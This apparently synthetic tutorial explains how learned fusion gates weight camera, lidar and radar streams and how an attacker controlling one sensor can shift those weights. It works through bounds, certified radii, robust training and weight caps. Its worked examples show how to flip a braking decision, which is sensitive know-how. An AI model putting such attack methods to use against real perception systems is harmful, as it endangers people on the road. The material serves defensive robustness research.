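# Limiting the Influence of Any One Input in Learned Sensor Fusion: Weight Bounds, Lipschitz Gates and Robust Gate Training

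## What does a learned fusion gate do, and how can one bad input mislead it?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one estimate of a machine's surroundings. The usual example is a self-driving car, which carries cameras, a lidar and a radar. The lidar times the reflections of infrared laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. The radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures speed. Each sensor's input is called a *stream*. In many current designs, a small neural network called the *gate* reads the present input and computes how heavily each stream should count in the result. The gate can, for example, give less weight to a camera that has snow on its lens. But an attacker who controls one sensor can use corrupted input to change the weights as well as the measurements. Designers can respond by bounding the weights, bounding how fast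 they change as the input changes, or training the gate on attacks, but each of these can remove some of the flexibility that makes the gate useful.

Combining several sensor streams is useful because their weaknesses differ. Cameras are cheap and record fine detail but perform poorly in low light. Lidar measures distance precisely, and radar keeps working in fog and rain, though at a coarser resolution. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describes a different kind of attack on each sensor: altered images for the camera, phantom points for the lidar, and false radio echoes for the radar.

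### From scores to weights

A gated fusion layer computes

$$z=\sum_i w_i(x)\,v_i(x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of stream $i$, and $x$ is all the inputs together. The *content* $v_i$ is what the stream contributes: features (numbers that a network has extracted from the raw data), scores, or finished predictions. The gate multiplies that content by the *fusion weight* $w_i$. The brackets show the detail that matters for security, which is that the camera's weight may depend on every input, including the lidar's, even though its content depends only on the camera's input.

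Many gates get their weights from a softmax. The gate gives each stream a score $s_i$, which can be any real number, and then sets

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose that on a clear day the scores are 2 for the camera, 1 for the lidar and 0 for the radar. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If glare then blinds the camera and its score drops to −2, the weights become 0.04, 0.71 and 0.26. The lidar's weight nearly triples even though its score hasn't changed, because softmax weights always sum to one and the other streams gain whatever one loses.

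*MMSense* (2025) applies this method to image, radar and lidar features. *When Vision-Language Model (VLM) Meets Beam Prediction* (2025), which selects the best radio beam from image, lidar and GPS data, also applies it and then computes the weighted sum above. *VLMFusionOcc3D* (Doruk and Ates, 2026) multiplies the scores by a learned factor before the softmax, which controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest-scoring input. For instance, doubling the clear-day scores would change the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

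The common alternative is a separate sigmoid for each stream, $w_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, which squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 without reference to the other scores. The clear-day scores then give 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. These add up to 2.11, and nothing forces a trade: all three weights can be near one, or all near zero. *Horizon3D* (2026) gates camera-derived and radar features in this way. "Independent" is a slightly misleading word for such gates, though. In *Horizon3D* each of the two gates reads both sets of features, so a change to the radar can still move the camera's weight. (*Horizon3D* and Doruk and Ates also set the weighted features side by side for later layers to mix, instead of adding them up. The weights do the same job.)

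*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of fusion. Early fusion joins raw data or low-level features. Mid-level fusion processes each stream separately and then merges the features. Late fusion keeps the streams apart until close to the output and often combines finished predictions. The formula fits mid-level and late fusion best, since early fusion leaves little separate content to weigh.

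### Why designers use gates

*Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion* (Shim and Li, 2018) starts from a 2017 design by Patel and colleagues that steered an unmanned ground vehicle using a camera and lidar. One layer took both sensor streams as input and produced a weight for each. The network multiplied each stream's features by its weight, so a weight of zero would shut off a broken sensor. A final layer turned the result into a steering command.

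Fixed fusion has no such switch, so losing one sensor can make it fail completely. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, removed the lidar input from standard camera-lidar detectors. Mean average precision, a detection score on which 100 is perfect, fell to 0.0, although the cameras were still working. Versions with learned gates and a separate camera-only pathway scored up to 34.7. The extra pathway and a training schedule with randomly missing sensors must also have contributed to that improvement.

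In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) come closer to isolating the gate's effect. They added a camera to a detector that already used lidar and radar, with a sigmoid gate that rates the reliability of each part of the image and multiplies the camera features by at least 0.2. On frames where snow, rain or fog hid the whole view, average precision was 59.0 without the camera, 55.6 with the camera but no gate, and 59.0 with both. On clear frames, the gated version reached 80.4, against 77.0 without a camera. The gate therefore prevented the loss on hidden frames while still letting the detector benefit from the camera on clear ones. A second detector showed a similar pattern on the hidden frames, scoring 38.8 without the camera, 30.8 with the camera but no gate, and 38.4 with both.

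*Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) plots the fusion weights over time for a model that takes barn recordings as two streams, a waveform and a spectrogram. When both streams are clean, the weights stay near 0.5. When noise begins in one stream at 0.6 seconds, weight shifts to the other. The model was trained on such noise, which probably explains much of the shift.

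A gate does not learn this skill automatically. Park and colleagues' system had an overall precision of 78.6 without a gate and 76.4 with a gate trained only to improve detection. Precision rose to 80.2 when they added training labels for how much weather had obscured each image. Shim and Li found that the most useful input did not always receive the largest weight, and they warn that corrupted inputs can receive misleadingly large weights. Gating by each stream's own confidence does not solve the problem. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), a system that combined text with tabular data had an error rate of 0.450 when its text stream failed. Confidence gating left the error rate unchanged because the failed stream stayed confident. Always using the better single stream would have given an error rate of 0.294.

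### From faults to attacks

All of these are *benign failures*, faults that nobody chose. Zhang and colleagues tested several: a dead lidar, a narrowed field of view, missing laser beams, lost camera views, fog, snow, rain, low sun and night. An attack may look the same in the data. Zhou and colleagues blur camera images in ways that imitate dust on the lens, and in ways that an attacker can cause by using sound to shake the camera's stabiliser. Under the strongest setting of one such blur, the average error of a gated depth estimator rose from 2.04 to 10.5. Weather affects the system at random, but an attacker searches for the input that does the most damage, and that input need not show any of the signs by which the gate has learned to recognise a broken sensor.

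Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, put this search into a formula. A *single-stream attack* on stream $i$ is the change

$$\delta^{(i)}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta,\;x_{-i}),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the whole model, $y$ the correct answer, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss (the number that measures how wrong the model is), and $x_{-i}$ the other streams, which stay clean. The symbol $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. In practice nobody can solve the maximisation exactly. Yang and colleagues approximate it for images and audio in ten steps: compute in which direction a small change to the input would raise the loss fastest, move that way, trim the total change back to the permitted size, repeat. This requires full knowledge of the model. An attacker without it can still try things out,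 as Zhou and colleagues do with their blurs, but will usually find something weaker than the true worst case.

For images, Yang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/256 or 16/256 of the brightness range, changes that a person would hardly notice. For text, they allow one replaced word per sentence. Limits of this kind suit digital attacks, in which someone alters the data after the sensor has recorded it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from physical attacks, which alter the scene or the signal itself. Physical changes can be huge, and a defense guaranteed only against small changes gives no guarantee against huge ones. A printed patch on a road sign covers few pixels but can change each of them completely. Spoofing feeds a sensor false but plausible signals, and jamming drowns out the real ones. For lidar, *ATLAS* (2026) tests the injection of 100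 to 1,000 false points and cites equipment that can inject 4,200, in any shape. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites an attack that can compromise about 7,000 points, or 99% of those across 83 degrees of the view.

Assuming that an attacker can tamper with only one stream is also a restriction, and some attackers will tamper with more. It is still a sensible starting point, because reaching two different sensors at once is harder than reaching one, and two clean streams out of three give the system, in principle, enough information to get the answer right. Researchers have mostly not tested whether it does. *SoK* (2025), a separate review of sensor attacks, found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been evaluated against a system with sensor fusion. The review also notes that fusion makes attacks harder, since a camera may still detect an object erased from the lidar data,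 but that it provides no formal guarantee.

### Two routes to the output

An attacker who controls one stream can corrupt its content or shift the fusion weights. An example with invented numbers shows how much shifting the weights adds to the attack. Suppose each stream gives a score for "obstacle ahead", positive for yes and negative for no. There is an obstacle, and the camera gives 3, the lidar 2 and the radar 1. With the clear-day softmax weights, the fused score is 2.58, and the car brakes.

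The attacker controls the radar. If the weights stay fixed, the radar's weight is only 0.09, and its score has to fall below −27.6 to make the fused score negative. But suppose the attacker finds a radar signal that also raises the gate's score for the radar from 0 to 4. The weights become 0.11 for the camera, 0.04 for the lidar and 0.84 for the radar. A radar score of −1 then lowers the fused score to −0.42, and the car drives on. Under the old weights, the same radar score would have given a fused score of 2.40.

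With a softmax gate, lowering the clean streams' gate scores works just as well as raising the radar's. A softmax responds only to differences between scores, so subtracting 4 from both the camera and lidar scores gives exactly the same weights as adding 4 to the radar score. With sigmoid gates, the two changes have different effects. Adding 4 to the radar's gate score raises its weight only from 0.50 to 0.98, and the fused score stays at a safe 3.12. Subtracting 4 from the other two gate scores reduces their weights to almost zero, and the fused score falls to −0.05. An attacker facing sigmoid gates therefore does better to lower the clean sensors' weights, which is possible whenever the gate reads all the streams together.

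Researchers have described both moves in a related setting, where separate vehicles share what they detect by radio. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, study a system that favours features from regions it rates as informative, and point out that malicious features placed in those regions may receive large weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, instead cause a genuine input to be rejected. They build an object that one chosen car fails to detect from its angle but the cars around it do detect. Software that identifies attackers by checking for disagreement then flags or suppresses the chosen car in up to 87.76% of scenarios, even though its data are genuine. Sensors on one car are not checked against each other in quite this way, but the same ambiguity arises. As Zhou and colleagues remark, a conflict between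 camera and radar shows that something is wrong without showing which of them is at fault.

### Three defenses and a conflict

Weight bounds set a maximum, and sometimes a minimum, for each stream's fusion weight, so even an extreme input can move the weight only to a known limit. They don't limit the stream's content. A Lipschitz-constrained gate limits how much its weights can change for a given change in the input, but a very large signal can still shift them substantially, and the content is again not limited. Robust gate training trains the gate and the fusion layers on single-stream attacks to reduce a bad input's influence through both its weight and its content, though it doesn't guarantee a limit on either.

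Robust gate training is a form of *adversarial training*. The trainer takes a batch of examples, searches for changes that make the current model fail, and updates the model to do better on the altered examples. It then repeats the process, since the updated model will have new weak spots. Yang and colleagues say that training an entire network this way takes a great deal of computing and lowers accuracy on clean data. Robust gate training tries to avoid both problems by training only the part that does the fusing.

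A gate that can ignore a failed camera can also be misled into ignoring a working one. In the earlier example, the gate correctly lowered the camera's weight from 0.67 to 0.04 when glare struck. An attacker who tampers with the lidar would want to cause the same drop on a clear day. Doruk and Ates happen to avoid this attack because they compute their weights from a description of the weather, supplied by the car's own data network, rather than from the sensors. A doctored image therefore cannot change the weights, but the gate also cannot lower the camera's weight when there is mud on the lens.

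## What determines how far one stream can move the fused decision?

The radar attack in the earlier example falsified the radar's content and also made the gate give the radar more weight. A little algebra separates these two effects exactly for any kind of gate.

Suppose an attacker alters stream $i$ and nothing else. The content of that stream changes from $v_i$ to $v_i'$. The other contents stay as they were, but all the weights may change, from $w_j$ to $w_j'$. Subtracting the old fused output from the new one, and adding and subtracting $w_i'v_i$ along the way, gives

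$$z'-z=\underbrace{w_i'\,(v_i'-v_i)}_{\text{content route}}+\underbrace{\sum_j (w_j'-w_j)\,v_j}_{\text{weight route}}.$$

In the radar example, the camera, lidar and radar had contents of 3, 2 and 1 and weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attack changed the weights to 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84 and the radar's content to −1. Calculated with unrounded weights, the content route lowered the fused score by 1.69 and the weight route lowered it by 1.30, a total drop of 2.99, from 2.58 to −0.42.

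The content route contains the new weight $w_i'$, which the attacker has already inflated. An attacker who can only falsify content lowers the score by just 0.18, because the radar keeps its old weight. One who can only shift the weights lowers it by 1.30, and one who does both lowers it by 2.99, about twice the sum of the separate effects. The extra 1.51 is the increase in the radar's weight multiplied by the change in its content.

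### How much harm the weights can do alone

The weight route contains only clean contents. It measures what happens when the gate redistributes its trust among honest reports, so the damage should depend on how much those reports differ. For a softmax gate this is easy to prove. The weights sum to one before and after the attack, so their changes sum to zero, and subtracting any fixed point $a$ from every content leaves the total as it was:

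$$\sum_j (w_j'-w_j)\,v_j=\sum_j (w_j'-w_j)(v_j-a).$$

If every content lies within a distance $R$ of $a$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\Big\|\sum_j (w_j'-w_j)\,v_j\Big\|\;\le\;R\sum_j |w_j'-w_j|.$$

In the example, the contents 3, 2 and 1 all lie within 1 of the point 2, so $R=1$. The absolute weight changes are 0.55, 0.20 and 0.75, and their unrounded sum gives a bound of 1.51. The weight changes actually moved the fused decision by 1.30. The sum can never exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when the gate moves all its weight off some streams and onto others, so weight changes can never move the decision by more than $2R$. A designer can keep the sum lower by limiting how fast the weights respond to the input, as a later section explains.

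When the clean streams agree perfectly, $R$ is zero and reweighting them with a softmax gate cannot change the fused score. Separate sigmoid gates lack this protection. If all three contents equal 3, the clear-day sigmoid weights give a fused score of about 6.3, and an attacker who drives the weights towards zero also drives the score towards zero. For sigmoids, $R$ must be the largest distance of any content from zero, which is usually much greater than the spread among the contents.

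(The split could also put the old weight $w_i$ in the content route. But then the falsified content $v_i'$ would move into the weight route, and the attacker could make $R$ as large as he liked.)

The same two effects appear in research on mixtures of experts, networks in which a gate, there called a router, weighs several subnetworks that all read the same input. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, bound the sensitivity of such a network by the weighted sensitivity of its experts plus a term for the router. With two experts whose outputs are $f_1$ and $f_2$, and weights $p$ and $1-p$, the router term works out as

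$$p(1-p)\,|f_1-f_2|\,\|s_1-s_2\|,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the vectors from which the router computes its scores. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the router is evenly split, 0.09 when one expert has 90% of the weight, and nearly zero when one expert has almost all of it. Small attacks on the weights therefore do most damage when the router is undecided and the experts disagree. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Puigcerver and colleagues found that attacks often changed which expert the router chose, yet the mixtures still withstood attacks better than ordinary networks of the same computing cost. Their explanation is that the experts were largely interchangeable, which amounts to a small $R$. Designers choose sensors because they differ, so sensor fusion may not be as lucky.

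Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, tried to measure the two effects separately. Their four-expert network correctly classified 92.14% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy fell to 54.67% under attacks designed to mislead only the router and to 3.11% under attacks designed to mislead only the experts. They conclude that the experts are more vulnerable than the router, and attribute this to the router's much simpler structure.

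The ranking is plausible but calls for caution, because the same attack method left accuracy at 52.54% when aimed at the whole network. Zhang, Xu and colleagues feed every altered image to both the router and the experts, so an image designed to fool the experts is also an attack on the whole network, whose true worst-case accuracy can therefore be no higher than 3.11%. The search against the whole network must have missed most of the successful attacks. A gate that switches between experts can make a system look more robust than it is by making such attacks harder to find.

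### The certified radius for fixed weights

Whether an attack changes the decision depends on how far it moves the output and how close the decision already was to changing. A *certified radius* combines the two into a size of input change below which the decision provably stays the same. It is easiest to derive when the weights are fixed, because the attack can then act only through the content route.

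Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive such a radius for a common kind of classifier. Each stream has its own encoder, a network that turns the raw input into features, and one linear layer turns all the features into a score for each class. Take the correct class $y$ and its closest rival $j$. For stream $m$, let $\phi_m$ be the features and let $W_{m,y}$ and $W_{m,j}$ be the rows of the linear layer that score the two classes. Three quantities matter:

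- The margin $\zeta_m=(W_{m,y}-W_{m,j})\cdot\phi_m\,/\,\|W_{m,y}-W_{m,j}\|$ is the distance of the stream's features from its own boundary between the two classes. It is negative if the stream on its own favours the rival.
- The integration factor $c_m=\|W_{m,y}-W_{m,j}\|$ is the strength with which that margin counts in the total. It does the job of a fusion weight, except that training fixes it once and for all.
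- The Lipschitz constant $\tau_m$ is the most that the margin can change per unit of change in the stream's input.

With two streams, the correct class leads the rival by

$$G=c_1\zeta_1+c_2\zeta_2+\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant difference between the two classes. The decision flips when $G$ reaches zero. A change of size $\|\delta\|$ in stream 1 lowers $\zeta_1$ by at most $\tau_1\|\delta\|$, and so lowers $G$ by at most $c_1\tau_1\|\delta\|$. To use up the whole lead, the attacker needs a change of at least

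$$r_1=\frac{c_1\zeta_1+c_2\zeta_2+\beta}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

The radius for stream 2 has the same numerator, but its denominator is $c_2\tau_2$. Yang, Wei and colleagues call the product $\eta_m=c_m\tau_m$ the *vulnerability indicator* of stream $m$. Since the streams share a numerator, the one with the larger indicator is the easier target. If the attacker controls both streams, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2}$.

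Suppose both margins are 1 and there is no bias term, but stream 1 is four times as sensitive as stream 2, with $\tau_1=4$ and $\tau_2=1$. If training has given the sensitive stream double weight, with $c_1=2$ and $c_2=1$, the lead is 3 and the indicators are 8 and 1. The certified radii are then 0.375 for stream 1 and 3 for stream 2, so the attacker will target stream 1. Reducing $c_1$ to 0.25 lowers the lead to 1.25, but it also makes both indicators 1 and both radii 1.25, which more than triples the certified radius of stream 1.

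Raising $c_1$ lowers the radius of stream 1, and lowering it lowers the radius of stream 2, so no other value does better by that measure. The radius of 1.25 is the sum of the radii the streams would have alone, $\zeta_m/\tau_m$, which are 0.25 for stream 1 and 1 for stream 2. With any number of streams with positive margins, if each integration factor is inversely proportional to its stream's Lipschitz constant, every single-stream radius equals this sum. Against an attacker who controls both streams, the best $c_1$ is 0.0625, which gives a radius of 1.03, compared with 0.88 at $c_1=0.25$.

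Scaling all the integration factors, and any bias term, by the same amount doesn't change the radii. With factors of 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, the lead doubles from 3 to 6, but each unit of attack also reduces it by twice as much, so the radii stay at 0.375 and 3. Trusting every sensor proportionally less is therefore no defense, because only the ratios matter. For a similar reason, $c_m$ alone is a poor measure of trust. If an encoder doubles its features and the linear layer halves its weights, $c_m$ halves and $\tau_m$ doubles, but their product and the network's output stay the same.

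A complete certificate applies the formula to every rival class and takes the smallest radius, because the nearest rival before the attack may not be the easiest to reach if another class has larger indicators. The radii also depend on units. A change of size 1 to an audio recording is not naturally comparable to a change of size 1 to a picture, so equal radii are the right target only if an attacker can make equally large changes in both.

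### Training for a larger radius

Ordinary training tends to produce the bad case in the example. A network trained on several streams together usually comes to rely on whichever is easiest to learn from, which Yang, Wei and colleagues call modality preference. Once the network predicts well from that stream, learning from the others lowers the training loss only slightly, so their margins stay small. The preferred stream gets a large $c_m$. If it also has a large $\tau_m$, the two multiply, and nothing in the usual training objective penalizes this.

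Their remedy, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training, first rebuilds the linear layer. Within each stream, the class vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, and separate adjustable weights set how much each stream counts for each class. This lets the trainer change the balance between streams without changing what each has learned. Training then has two steps. The first adds a term to the usual objective to enlarge the smallest margin among the streams. The second freezes the encoders and class vectors and adjusts only the weights to raise the average certified radius, which is a learned version of moving $c_1$ from 2 towards 0.25.

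The main test used Kinetics-Sounds, a set of ten-second video clips showing 31 kinds of human action, with sound and pictures as the two streams. The attacks used the step-by-step search described in the previous section, with a total change of at most 1.0 in Euclidean length. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Training | Clean | Vision attacked | Audio attacked | Vision missing | Audio missing |
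|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.643 | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.480 | 0.230 |
| Adversarial training | 0.656 | 0.632 | 0.369 | 0.482 | 0.262 |
| Two-step training | 0.758 | 0.682 | 0.327 | 0.560 | 0.591 |
| Two-step and adversarial | 0.762 | 0.698 | 0.464 | 0.547 | 0.626 |

The jointly trained model keeps 96% of its clean accuracy under the vision attack but only 17% under the audio attack. Two-step training nearly triples accuracy under the audio attack, from 0.110 to 0.327. Some of this gain reflects a better model overall, since clean accuracy also rose, but the share of clean accuracy kept under the audio attack also rises, to 43%. Under the vision attack, the share falls slightly, to 90%. The worked example showed the same tradeoff, in which the more robust stream lost some of its surplus radius.

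The missing-stream columns help show when adaptive fusion would be useful. With joint training, the model is less accurate when its audio is attacked (0.110) than when it has no audio (0.230). Two-step training raises accuracy without audio to 0.591, but it also widens the gap between attacked and missing audio from 0.120 to 0.264. A system that could recognise the attack and drop the audio would close this gap, which a fixed-weight model cannot do. Dropping the pictures under an attack of this size would reduce accuracy, because the model is still more accurate with attacked pictures than with none.

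Two-step training doesn't replace training on attacks. Under the audio attack, adversarial training alone did better than two-step training, 0.369 against 0.327, and combining them did better than either. The gains also vary by dataset. On UCF101, a set of action videos that the model receives as colour frames and as maps of motion, accuracy under an attack on both streams rose only from 0.431 to 0.433, compared with a rise from 0.268 to 0.468 on Kinetics-Sounds. On Food101, which pairs photographs of dishes with text, the model depends so heavily on the text that accuracy without it rose only from 0.050 to 0.076. When Yang, Wei and colleagues tested the steps separately, they found that the second step alone evened out the vulnerability indicators only marginally, because the neglected stream had not learned enough to be worth more weight.

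In *SAGG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used Kinetics-Sounds, and their plainly trained model had the same clean accuracy, 64.3%. They estimated the Lipschitz constants of its encoders as 8.74 for audio and 6.31 for vision. The audio constant is larger, as expected, but a ratio of 1.4 seems too small to explain the difference between 0.110 and 0.616. If the two groups' models are similar, much of that difference probably comes from the larger weight on audio.

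Their own method trains only on examples in which no stream's feature vector has a length that suggests corruption. It reduced the constants to 4.83 and 4.26 and raised the average certified radius for equal changes to both streams from 0.073 to 0.185. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also state a radius for a single attacked stream, the lead divided by $2L_m$, where $L_m$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant multiplied by the norm of that stream's part of the linear layer. This follows the same logic as before but gives a looser result, because it allows the scores of the correct class and its rival to each move by the maximum amount in opposite directions.

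Although these radii are called "certified", they are only estimates. Their constants come from the encoders' slopes on the validation data, and an encoder could be steeper between those examples. The radii are also small. The two groups may scale their inputs differently, but 0.073 and 0.185 are both far below the attack size of 1.0 in the table. At that size, the formula helps explain which stream will fail first but doesn't guarantee that any stream will withstand the attack.

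### The same bound for late fusion

*Multimodal Negative Learning* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to late fusion, where the system averages the streams' final predictions. It replaces the margin with $\xi_m$, the amount by which stream $m$ scores the correct class above the rival, and the integration factors with fusion weights $w_m$ that sum to one. The vulnerability indicator becomes $\eta_m=w_m\tau_m$. For an attacker who controls both streams, the certified radius is the correct class's combined lead, $w_1\xi_1+w_2\xi_2$, divided by $\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2}$.

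If only stream 1 is under attack, the same steps as before shrink the denominator to $w_1\tau_1$. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 have the same ratio as the factors of 2 and 1 in the earlier example and give the same radii, 0.375 and 3. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give a radius of 1.25 for both streams.

Gong and colleagues use the bound to justify a training method that enlarges the weaker stream's margin. If one stream gives the correct class a higher probability on an example and has a larger margin over the rival class, the other is trained to match how the first spreads probability over the *wrong* classes. Ordinary training handles the correct class. The method is meant to let the weaker stream rule out wrong classes without imitating the stronger stream's choice, so that it keeps whatever it alone can detect.

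They infer from the theorem that larger margins make a system more robust, but this holds only if $\tau_m$ stays fixed. If stream 1 in the example doubles all its scores, both its margin and its Lipschitz constant double. At weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the radius for an attack on stream 1 falls from 1.25 to 0.75, while the radius for stream 2 rises to 1.5.

The experiments gave encouraging results under noise but did not test attacks. On MVSA, a set of social media posts with images and text, the new training raised the score of a system with equal fixed weights from 63.46% to 74.03% at a medium noise level and from 55.16% to 63.01% at the highest. The gains nearly disappeared with a fusion method that adjusts its weights to each example. Its score fell from 74.40% to 74.07% at the medium level and rose from 63.09% to 63.78% at the highest. Gong and colleagues suggest that such methods give a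 weak stream less weight, so improving its margin matters less, as one would expect from the numerator $w_1\xi_1+w_2\xi_2$.

### What changes when the weights can move

Both theorems assume the weights stay fixed during the attack. The classifier of Yang, Wei and colleagues does have fixed weights. Gong and colleagues allow the weights to differ between examples, but their proof uses the same weights for an example before and after the attack. That step fails for a gate that reads the attacked input, because the attack can change the weights.

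The error can be large. In the balanced late-fusion system above, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, both margins are 1, and each stream has a certified radius of 1.25. If a change to stream 1 also makes the gate give that stream nearly all the weight, little is left for the sturdier stream, whose margin accounted for most of the protection. The lead after the attack is $1-4w_1'\|\delta\|$, which reaches zero when $\|\delta\|$ is just above 0.25, about a fifth of the certified radius.

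An attacker can sometimes flip the decision without falsifying any stream's content. Suppose stream 1 is wrong on a clean example, with a margin of −1, and stream 2 is right, with a margin of +1. At weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the system is correct with a lead of 0.6. If a change to either input shifts the gate toward stream 1, the decision flips once $w_1$ passes 0.5. At that point each weight has changed by 0.3, so with $R=1$ the bound on the weight route is 0.6, exactly the lead the attacker had to overcome.

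For an input-dependent softmax gate, then, the decision is safe against an attack on stream $i$ as long as

$$w_i'\,\tau_i\,\|\delta\|+R\sum_j|w_j'-w_j|\;<\;\sum_j w_j\,\xi_j,$$

where $R$ is now half the difference between the largest and smallest margins $\xi_j$ against the rival class. Using the fixed-weight radius for a gated system amounts to replacing $w_i'$ with $w_i$ and dropping the second term.

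*CLARGA* (Patapati, 2025) makes this omission for a lost stream rather than an attacked one. The system combines its streams using softmax weights computed from the inputs, and replaces any missing stream with a learned placeholder. According to its theorem, losing stream $k$ changes the fused output by at most $L\beta_k\|x_k\|$, where $L$ is the encoder's Lipschitz constant and $\beta_k$ is the stream's fusion weight. A stream with a small weight would therefore be safe to lose. But the proof sketch treats the attention coefficients as fixed, when replacing a stream changes the scores used to compute them. In the radar example, the same reasoning would have counted only 0.18 of the 2.99.

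Yang, Wei and colleagues extend their theorem to networks whose streams interact before the final layer. Each margin can depend on both inputs, with a separate Lipschitz constant for each input's effect on it, but the factors $c_m$ stay fixed. Formally, this could cover a gate if the weight is counted as part of the margin, but their method gave mixed results on networks with interacting streams. On a transformer, in which the two streams influence each other throughout, they used only the first training step because the second went beyond their assumptions. Accuracy rose from 0.228 to 0.237 under an audio attack and fell from 0.431 to 0.428 under a vision attack. A pretrained transformer gained more, rising from 0.087 to 0.208 when both streams were attacked.

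Including the gate in the margins also hides the need to bound the content. The product of a weight and its content changes when either one changes, and a change in the weight alters the product in proportion to the size of the content. Even a very steady gate therefore gives no finite Lipschitz constant for the product unless the content is also bounded.

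## How do upper and lower bounds on fusion weights work?

When a gate reads the attacked input, the attacker can raise both the corrupted stream's weight $w_i'$ and the total change in the weights, which are quantities in the safety condition. A *cap* $c$ is an upper bound on a stream's weight and a *floor* $f$ is a lower bound, and both hold for every input. With a cap, the designer can replace $w_i'$ in the condition with $c$, which is known before any attack.

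In the late-fusion example, the sensitive stream's certified radius was 1.25 when its weight stayed at 0.2, but fell to about 0.25 when the gate could raise that weight to nearly 1. Capping the weight at 0.3 guarantees a lead of at least $1-1.2\|\delta\|$ after an attack, which gives a radius of 0.83. Each stream can have its own cap, and sensitive streams are the natural candidates for low ones.

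### Where the excess weight goes

Clipping any weight above a cap and then dividing by the new total, so that the weights sum to one again, doesn't enforce the cap, because the division raises the clipped weight back above it. For example, clipping the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) at 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.05, 0.05), which adds up to 0.6, and dividing by 0.6 brings the first weight back up to 0.83. Stronger attacks make the failure worse, because a raw weight $w$ above the cap $c$ ends up at $c/(c+1-w)$, which grows with $w$. With the same cap of 0.5, a raw weight of 0.99 becomes 0.98.

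Skipping the division would preserve the cap, but the total weight would vary with the input. An attacker could then shrink the fused output, and the earlier bound on the weight route would fail because it requires a constant total.

The fix is to hold the first stream at 0.5 and share its excess of 0.4 among the others, which gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the other weights are unequal, the designer must choose how to divide the excess. One option is the constrained softmax, which *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins, 2018) applied to translation. Among all weights that respect the cap, it selects those closest to the ordinary softmax weights by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This multiplies every uncapped weight by the same factor. *Projection onto the capped simplex*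 (Wang and Lu, 2015) uses straight-line distance instead, which adds the same amount to every uncapped weight.

Suppose the gate outputs (0.9, 0.099, 0.001) because the third sensor is dead, and the first weight is then capped at 0.5. Multiplying the other two weights by 5 gives (0.5, 0.495, 0.005), so the dead sensor still has almost no influence. Adding 0.2 to each of them instead gives (0.5, 0.299, 0.201), so the dead sensor gets a fifth of the total weight.

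Multiplying has its own weakness because it magnifies small shifts. Suppose the attacked stream has a raw weight of 0.98, and the attacker can also make the gate swap the other two weights from 0.015 and 0.005 to 0.005 and 0.015. After multiplication, those weights change from 0.375 and 0.125 to 0.125 and 0.375. Multiplication turns a total change of 0.02 into 0.5, whereas adding would leave it at 0.02. An attacker whose stream is already at the cap can therefore use small shifts to choose which clean stream gets more weight.

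Sharing out the excess weight can also push a second stream over the cap. With weights of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and a cap of 0.4, the last two weights must be doubled to fill the remaining 0.6, which raises the second to 0.5. Capping that stream too gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). An algorithm in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) handles this by sorting the weights and finding how many belong at the cap before it scales the rest.

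### Which bounds are possible

In the last example, the third stream received 0.2 although the gate had given it only 0.05. This was unavoidable because the weights were capped but still had to add up to 1. If none of $n$ weights exceeds $c$, their sum is at most $nc$, so the cap must be at least $1/n$. By the same reasoning, a floor can be at most $1/n$. If either bound is exactly $1/n$, all the weights are equal and the gate can't change them.

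Malaviya and colleagues ran into this limit. They gave each source word a budget of attention for the whole translation, and a long translation could use up all the budgets, leaving no permissible weights. They fixed this by adding a dummy word with an unlimited budget. A fusion system could similarly send the excess weight to a constant input that no sensor controls.

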